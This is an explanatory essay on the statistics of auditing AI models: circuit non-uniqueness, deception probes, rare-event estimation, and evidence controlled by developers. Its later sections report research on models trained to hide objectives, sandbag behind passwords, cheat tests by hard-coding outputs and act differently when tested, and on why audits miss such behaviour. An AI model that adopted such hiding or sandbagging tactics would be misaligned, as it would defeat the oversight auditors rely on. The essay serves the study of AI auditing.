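There are only two inputs, so an auditor can test both and eliminate sampling risk. All three explanations still reproduce the output on both inputs. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one, since A alone and B alone are equally simple. The last two columns do identify it, because only the explanation with both components predicts what happens when the auditor changes one of them. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the explanations.

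Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations.

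These networks are tiny, and the result may not carry over to language models in the same form. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should explain why. They also discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for an engineer, but an auditor who wants to report that a model reaches its answers in one particular way has to rule out the alternatives.

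### Putting circuits to the test

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply formal tests to circuits. It set three strict requirements. The circuit should do the task about as well as the full model (equivalence), the rest of the network should retain nothing useful for the task (independence), and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections (minimality).

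They tested six published circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built by hand to contain a known circuit, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models:

| Circuit's task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Complete a code comment | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name the person who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
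| Choose a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study. About half the connections in the circuit for choosing a later year were unnecessary. But all four circuits did better than random circuits of the same size, so the researchers who discovered them had found real structure in the models.

Shi and colleagues presume that a circuit meets the equivalence and independence requirements, so passing either test is weaker evidence than failing it. Their equivalence test allows a circuit to lose to the full model on up to 60% of inputs. If the test has a 5% risk of wrongly failing a good circuit, a circuit that loses on 70% of inputs would pass 89% of the time with 20 inputs but almost never with 500.

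One result depended on which of two standard methods the researchers used to remove a circuit. When they replaced its activations with values from a similar prompt, removing the circuit for either GPT-2 task did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero.

### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

Mahale measured how much such choices matter when someone has to rely on the result. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a circuit could be part of that description. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file compatible descriptions.

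The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to name the person who receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software:

- how to score the connections
- how to replace the activations of removed connections
- which altered prompts supply the replacements
- how to measure whether the circuit works
- how strict to be about the circuit's size
- how to word the prompts
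- which prompts to sample

Mahale publicly registered the plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. A fixed program then translated each circuit into a short statement of which layers matter most (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit has few, some or many components.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. In the others, no circuit met the size rule. Two statements drawn at random from the 7,561 differ 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

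| What the two specifications have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same replacement for removed activations | 70.1% |
| Same measure of whether the circuit works | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with only the layers compared | 27.1% |

Using the same sample of prompts made almost no difference to how often pairs disagreed, so a larger sample would hardly have helped. Of the seven choices, agreeing on the measure of success reduced disagreement the most, but most pairs still disagreed. The last row comes from a separate calculation that leaves the number of components out of the statement and compares only circuits with the same number of connections. More than a quarter of those pairs still pointed to different layers. Random circuits compared in the same way disagreed 38% of the time, so the real circuits do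 carry some information.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. An analyst lists every defensible specification, runs them, and finds the share π\* that gives the most common statement. The statement is "filable" at tolerance α if

π\* ≥ 1 − α.

The share must be at least 95% for a tolerance of 5%, 90% for 10% and 80% for 20%. The actual share was 41%. Even when a method meets the rule at a tolerance of 20%, two analysts who each pick a specification at random could disagree up to 36% of the time (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The rule also measures only consistency, so a method that always identified the early layers as the cause would pass.

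Another possibility is that the circuits look different but do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this when the statistics of the inputs varied but the task stayed the same. Mahale tested for it by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy, so they were not interchangeable, at least in Mahale's study.

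The 73% figure comes from one small, old model and one task, so it can't be treated as a general rate for interpretability. Mahale had registered a repeat on a second model but not yet run it. The size rule discarded 52% of the specifications overall, but the share ranged from 0.3% to 78% depending on the measure of success, so a single measure supplied more than half of the surviving statements. The calculation also weights every specification equally, whereas real analysts tend to use a few popular settings. They would probably agree more often, though partly out of shared habit.

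Some disagreement between circuits may reflect real differences inside the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on one grammar task, choosing between singular and plural verbs, in several sentence patterns. The circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups by pattern, with almost no overlap. A better scoring method made circuits more stable across new samples of sentences from the same pattern, but it can't merge two circuits that really are different. In that situation, the task has no single circuit, so an auditor has to name the sentence patterns that a claim covers.

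### Correcting for an imperfect probe

A claim about how often something happens requires a known error rate, though not a unique explanation. Suppose 1% of a million logged replies are lies, and a probe catches 95% of the lies (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies.

| | Lies | Honest replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |

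The probe flags 1.94% of the replies, nearly twice the true rate of lying, and about half of the flags are wrong. The auditor has run the probe on every reply, so none of this is sampling error.

If the auditor knows both error rates, a standard formula corrects the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and it works equally well for probes. Let π be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false-alarm rate. The flagged share *f* consists of lies caught and false alarms:

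f = sπ + a(1 − π), and therefore π = (f − a) / (s − a).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the example, it gives (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.01, the correct answer. It corrects only the total, so the auditor still doesn't know which flags are wrong.

When lies are rare, the auditor needs a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the probe flagged 10 of 1,000 honest replies, the 95% range for that rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate of lying could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 honest replies. With too few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one correction rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected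 rates were below zero.

An auditor can collect more honest replies, but may have no way to learn how many real lies the probe misses. A sensitivity measured on instructed lies may not apply to others, as probes' poor results on new kinds of lie suggest. The table below shows what happens if 1% of replies are lies and the auditor assumes a sensitivity of 95% in every case:

| Actual sensitivity | Share flagged | "Corrected" rate of lying |
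|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.94% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 1.49% | 0.52% |
| 20% | 1.19% | 0.20% |
| 4% | 1.03% | 0.03% |

In the last row, the estimate is about one-thirtieth of the true rate, and a larger log would only narrow the range around that wrong estimate. The auditor also can't work out the probe's sensitivity from the share of replies it flags, because the same share is consistent with very different sensitivities. If the probe flags 1.49% of replies, the true rate could be 0.5% with a sensitivity of 95%, or 16% with a sensitivity of 4%.

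The correction formula doesn't help if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with customer-service agents in which an AI judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected defect rate was still no higher than zero.

The difference estimator doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere, because the auditor checks a random sample from the log itself. But the auditor needs a check that can tell lies from honest replies, and there may be no such check for strategic deception, the most worrying kind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends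 on what the model believes and intends.

Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it may simply be reacting to her name rather than trying to deceive her. A model that makes false statements in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what the model treats as true, in which case its answer is honest.

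To get around the problem, Smith and colleagues consider detecting any statement the model itself treats as false, whatever its purpose. They also consider taking labels from the model's written reasoning, training models to deceive, and collecting cases from ordinary use. They think these methods are worthwhile but probably insufficient. To tell a reflex from a strategy, they suggest changing the situation and watching whether the behaviour changes too. A model that deceives for a purpose should behave differently when deception no longer serves that purpose.

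### What would make the findings auditable

A regulator could fix the whole protocol, so that every auditor used the same software and settings. Fixing only one setting would achieve little, judging by Mahale's results. With the whole protocol fixed, two auditors would get the same circuit, and neither could try different settings until one gave a convenient result. The choice of protocol would still be partly arbitrary. In the network with two redundant components, for example, a protocol might return A every time and never return B.

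Pre-registration lets the auditor choose the method, but only before seeing the results. This prevents selective reporting, though it doesn't fix a poor measure. In one of Mahale's registered comparisons, the real circuits looked less consistent than random ones because the comparison mixed circuits of different sizes. The result reversed when Mahale compared circuits of the same size.

A second, independent analyst can reveal that a conclusion depends on the method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but the methods of the first two had made direct comparison impossible. A disagreement is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which analyst is right. Agreement between two analysts is also weak evidence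 that a conclusion is stable, because two random specifications in Mahale's study gave the same statement 27% of the time, and analysts who use the same default settings may make the same mistakes.

Reporting the spread across many settings is more informative, and it doesn't take thousands of runs. After a first run produces a claim, the auditor can draw further settings at random from a list fixed in advance. If 14 in a row support the claim, the zero-fault formula gives 95% confidence that at least 80% of the listed settings would. Raising that 80% to 95%, at the same confidence, takes 59 in a row. This turns the choice of settings into sampling risk, but only for the settings on the list. If every listed method has the same flaw, they will all give the same wrong answer.

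Lan and colleagues want the research community to develop auditing guidelines on an open platform, where researchers could also post failed replications, criticisms and partial results that don't fit into papers. Early examples of guidelines include testing each method on random models, using several sets of prompts, and following up a probe with an intervention. They also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. This would make omitted checks and cherry-picked examples easier to spot, but it would not supply labelled examples of strategic deception or single out one circuit when many fit the data. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on such a system until people have tried and refined it.

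An auditor can avoid much of the trouble by reporting the effect of an intervention instead of claiming to have found a mechanism. The auditor can test the claim "Disabling these ten heads reduces the rate of false answers on this set of prompts from 20% to 5%" on a random sample, with a stated risk of error. Claiming that "these ten heads are the mechanism for deception" would also imply that no other explanation fits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that descriptions in words should yield predictions that an intervention could prove wrong. If a description indicates that the model suspects a test, for example, altering that part of the activation should change how the model behaves.

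Claims about predicted effects still need a reliable way to score the outcome, and they hold only for the interventions and inputs the auditor sampled.

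## Can a sample show that something harmful is absent?

A random sample can show that faults are rare, but not that there are none. In a model with a million features, the claim that less than 5% of the features contribute to deception would still be true if 49,999 of them did.

Rare faults matter because people use AI models so much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply will give about one a day if it answers a million queries a day. To show by random sampling that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about three million replies, none of them harmful.

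### The chance of catching a rare fault

Suppose an SAE has 1,000,000 features, exactly one of which is harmful, and the auditor inspects 10,000 at random. The chance that the sample includes the harmful one is 10,000/1,000,000, or 1%. In general, if *d* of *N* items are faulty and the auditor inspects *n*, the chance of including at least one faulty item is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. When *d* is small compared with *N*, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ.

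| Harmful features in a million | Chance that 10,000 inspections include one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 95% | 9,900 |

After 10,000 clean inspections, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 300 features are harmful. But those inspections are almost no evidence against there being a single harmful feature. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that exactly one feature was harmful and a 90% chance that none were, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% only to 9.9%.

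These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful feature they inspect. If they recognise only half, the 1% chance falls to 0.5%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when it checks whether a country has secretly removed nuclear material from its declared stores. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the agency's measure of performance. It is the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to yield a "significant quantity" of material, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The agency uses an approximation to the exact formula:

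n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where β is the acceptable chance of missing every defective item.

Suppose a store has 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and a thief takes 8 kg by emptying four of them. For a 95% chance of checking at least one empty container, inspectors need to check 264 containers by the approximation and 263 by the exact formula. If the thief instead took half the contents of eight containers, about 156 checks would give the same chance of including one of them, but a half-empty container is harder to recognise than an empty one. If the thief took 16 grams from every container, any container checked would be short, but inspectors would have to notice a shortfall of 0.8%. They therefore combine quick checks of many items with precise measurements of a few.

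The IAEA can plan this way because it knows how much material would have to be missing to matter, and so roughly how many items would have to be defective. An AI auditor has no such minimum. One feature might be enough to make a model dangerous, or the harmful behaviour might be spread over thousands of features that each look harmless.

### Looking where a fault is likely

An auditor who wants to find a single harmful feature needs to rank the features before inspecting any closely. Labelling all million features with the cheaper agent described earlier would cost only about $6,000. The auditor could then use the labels to rank the features and save slower tests, such as patching, for the 10,000 most suspicious.

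Suppose the screen places a harmful feature in its top 1% nine times in ten. The same 10,000 inspections then find it 90% of the time instead of 1%, provided the auditor recognises it. Finding nothing would lower an initial 10% probability that the feature exists to 1.1%.

The auditor can't learn the 90% figure from the model under audit, because nobody knows which of its features are harmful. The usual solution is to plant known problems and count how many the screen catches. If it catches 27 of 30, the best estimate is 90%. But a screen that catches only 76% of such problems would do at least that well 5% of the time, so the auditor can claim only a rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence. At 76%, a clean audit reduces the 10% suspicion to 2.6%. Catching 29 out of 29 planted problems would support a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence.

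The test should cover the whole audit, because an auditor may fail to recognise a harmful feature that the screen ranked highly. If the screen and the inspection each independently succeed 90% of the time, the audit finds only 81% of harmful features.

The calculation also assumes that the planted problems are a random sample of the problems that might occur. There is no list of real hidden problems to sample from, so the 76% applies only to problems like those the auditor planted.

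### How auditors have done against planted problems

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rated its answers, even by exploiting that system's errors, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. Teams with more access did better, and Seth and Sankarapu note that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that was denied the training data.

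Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the 95% range for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the range applies only to how often similar teams would find this one objective.

Auditors did much worse in a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

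In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their failures look natural. A deception probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but it also flagged benign models with odd behavior, so the auditors found its results hard to trust.

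In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But similar training also improved some benign models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for removing sandbagging, even where the training can't reliably detect it. They state that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few for any statistical guarantee.

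*AuditBench* replaced human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed far more trials. Its main set of models consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

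The agent's success depended about as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. The researchers had trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, and had used either a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker method, and in 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger one. On that harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

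Useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right conclusion. For a model trained to cheat on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results, an SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Testing only whether a tool reveals relevant evidence would therefore overstate how often an audit succeeds.

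The large number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. There are only 14 behaviours, so an auditor who wants to know how often a new behaviour would be found has at most 14 independent observations. Even if the 14 were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, an agent that found all of them every time would only support the claim that the detection rate is at least about 81%.

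### How far planted problems resemble real ones

Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. The behaviours in *AuditBench* came from narrow extra training, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of what a model represents. A problem that developed gradually throughout training might leave less distinct traces. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that retraining may work better on password-locked models than on a model that underperforms to protect a goal.

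In other ways, planted problems may be harder to find than real ones. The red team trained sandbagging into its models directly, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing, and auditors couldn't catch it by reading their reasoning. A real sandbagger might reveal itself in its written reasoning as it works out a strategy. But it might also adapt when auditors try to expose it, which would make it harder to catch.

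Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so an auditor should plant problems in several ways and report the results separately. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a problem, and the audit finds nothing. Ignoring false alarms, that chance falls to 5.1% if the audit's detection rate is 51.3%, but only to 8.0% if the rate is 22.2%. If the auditor can't tell which kind of planted problem is closer to the real one, it is safer to base a claim on the lower rate.

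Zhou and colleagues hold that an adaptive audit can certify a model only if the auditor's strategy would find a failure if there were one. Planted problems also help to check this condition. A strategy that misses most of them clearly doesn't meet it, but one that finds them all might still miss a different kind of failure.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

An auditor can try to calculate how likely a rare event is instead of waiting for it to appear in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways to do this. They used language models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token.

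They first measured how often this happened for each token, using about 4.3 billion forward passes for each model and kind of text, and then chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method was then allowed only 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to give a useful estimate.

The first approach, importance sampling, makes the event more common in the sample and uses weights to correct for this. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. An auditor who suspects this word puts it into one prompt in ten and gives each prompt with the word a weight of (1/1,000,000) / (1/10), or 0.00001. If 100 of 1,000 prompts contain the word and the model misbehaves on all 100, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

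In this example the auditor already knew the word. Wu and Hilton used gradients to search for inputs that favoured the chosen token. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero.

Their second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding an example. In its best version, the researchers recorded the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the token. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

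Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton explain why importance sampling might fail in the most important cases. If a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives one particular output, although the probability of that output is easy to estimate. A model with a secret password could present the same difficulty, because the auditor can't find the password by gradually improving a guess.

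In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same small models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which an auditor wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as zero, and activation extrapolation tended to overestimate it.

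Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the overall probability is one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low because it assumed the wrong distribution of activations. Estimates for the same token varied much less between runs than the errors varied between tokens, so getting the same answer twice isn't a sign that it is right. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that overestimates may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk.

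### Rare replies from larger models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model the same 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get around its safety training, and used another model to judge the replies. The table shows the share of questions that produced at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One reply per question | 10,000 replies per question |
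|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single reply used the most likely token at each step, while the 10,000 replies used random sampling. With so many replies, even rare errors by the judge could affect the result. If it wrongly flagged an average of one in every 10,000 harmless replies, about 63% of questions would have at least one flagged reply even if the model never gave a harmful one.

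To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations so that it complied with harmful requests more often. They sampled replies from this unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Generating 500 replies of 500 tokens each takes about 250,000 forward passes per question. The auditor must also be able to change activations and read the original model's output probabilities.

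The unsafe version must produce every important kind of harmful reply that the original can give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failure to do this "under-coverage". Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts and another kind nine times in 100,000, but the unsafe version almost never gives the second kind. The estimate will usually be near one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, and its margin of error may look small because the missing replies don't appear in the data.

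For certain simple networks, researchers can estimate the probability of rare events without running any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. With the same compute, the method's estimates of average outputs had, in some cases, less than a hundredth of the squared error of sampling, and its advantage for rare events grew as the events became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, so this doesn't yet give auditors a way to examine a trained language model.

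### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries to predict the worst result in a much larger set. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. Even when a test produces no harmful reply, some queries were more likely to produce one than others.

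The method relies on a pattern among the most dangerous queries. As the number of queries, *n*, grows, the quantity −ln(−ln p) for the worst query rises roughly in a straight line against ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. In this simplified example, the first two probabilities are measured and the last two are forecasts:

| Queries | Probability for the worst query |
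|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in an example that used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as an upper limit.

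Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single forward pass per query. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer required 100 to 500 replies per query. Angell and colleagues later reduced the sampling needed by using importance sampling, and used a similar extrapolation to predict harm on untested queries. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

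The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same population as the test set, and that the worst queries follow the same trend as less harmful ones. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password may show no such trend, because prompts without the password may all carry the same risk.

### Proving a limit instead of sampling

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, with no sampling risk. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 very small models that each read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The researchers then used their understanding of the models to find shorter proofs.

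They had worked out that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. One proof used the structure of the network to show that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on many others. Shorter proofs replaced parts of the calculation with approximations and assumed the worst about whatever the approximations left out. Across 102 strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees:

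| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| One of the shorter proofs | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees weaken because small errors add up. If nobody can explain why errors in different parts of the network cancel, the proof must assume the worst case, in which they all add up. As a result, the calculated error bound in one case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

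If a model correctly answers all 63 inputs in a random sample, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 95.31%. The proof removes the remaining 5% risk, but it still allows as many as 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs to be wrong. Only a proof of 100% accuracy would show that there are no errors.

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. The method gave a meaningful limit for individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that some attention patterns persist when the input changes slightly. It also tests whether this helps with removing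 parts of a network, but only on a model with 1,218 parameters.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses an automatic solver to check a small circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark. The solver confirmed that the circuit met its specification on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to its final activations would not alter the result. The proof covers a specially adjusted version of the circuit, so it doesn't apply to the original model. An auditor could test the original on every prompt with 1,280 forward passes, but would not get the solver's guarantee about small changes to the activations.

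## What if the developer controls what the auditor sees?

A sample, or even a proof, applies only to the model and records the auditor received. Suppose an auditor draws 299 random replies from a developer's log and finds no faults, which gives 95% confidence that less than 1% of the logged replies are faulty. If the log holds only 90% of the model's replies, all the missing 10% could be faulty, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Reading the entire log would lower that limit only to 10%. If the auditor doesn't know how much is missing, the sample sets no useful limit on the overall rate.

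### How evidence can be unrepresentative

An auditor can get a misleading picture of a model even when the developer is honest. The developer may update the model after the audit, or serve customers a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may also send requests to a different version when the usual one is busy. A log may cover only some products, and an SAE's list of features may be incomplete. An engineer who supplies example prompts may pick familiar ones, which the model tends to handle well.

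A developer may also withhold unfavourable results. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The test results then won't describe ordinary use, even if the weights and the log are genuine. A developer could use any of these routes to mislead an auditor deliberately, and the evidence might look the same as if the problem were accidental.

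### What financial auditors do about it

Financial auditors test whether a company's records are accurate and whether they are complete. A test of completeness has to start from something outside the records, because checking recorded sales can't reveal unrecorded ones. To test a developer's log, an auditor could obtain 299 replies from the model through ordinary customer accounts and look for them in the log. If all of them are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log contains at least 99% of replies of that kind. If the auditor also checks 299 replies from the log and finds no faults, the two results together limit the overall fault rate to about 2%, with a total risk of error of at most 10%. This limit doesn't cover the developer's internal use of the model, which customer accounts can't reach.

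Financial auditors also confirm a company's bank balance by writing to the bank, which replies to them directly. Similarly, an auditor of an AI model could use records of its replies that business customers and cloud companies reselling the model may have. Even an imperfect second source can help. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) simulated a platform that changed its answers to hide discrimination. Comparing those answers with a second source exposed the change 57% to 80% of the time for three kinds of manipulation.

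Some checks, such as counting the cash in a shop, work best without warning. But current regulatory practice requires AI auditors to notify platforms in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). The paper also mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticised because the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. A platform could also change its model once the auditor leaves, a possibility that *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) includes in its analysis. Unannounced tests should therefore continue after the audit.

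### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A model's weights cost a great deal to produce and fit in a file that a thief could copy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for deeper access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, but warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft and tampering, including by governments. Even ordinary access carries risks, and Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to extract training data or to train a competing model on the replies.

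Logs also raise a privacy problem because they contain other people's conversations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that EU regulators who handle personal data may use only what is necessary and proportionate. Random sampling helps because an auditor who reads 299 conversations intrudes on far fewer people than one who takes the whole log.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions the developer sees may end up in the training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A good safeguard therefore lets each side check what it needs to without learning the other's secrets.

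### Fixing the evidence before the draw

The simplest safeguard is for the developer to commit to the model's weights before the audit by publishing their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is typically 256 bits long regardless of the file's size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the developer later substitutes another model, anyone who can hash the weights again can detect it. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 14 minutes.

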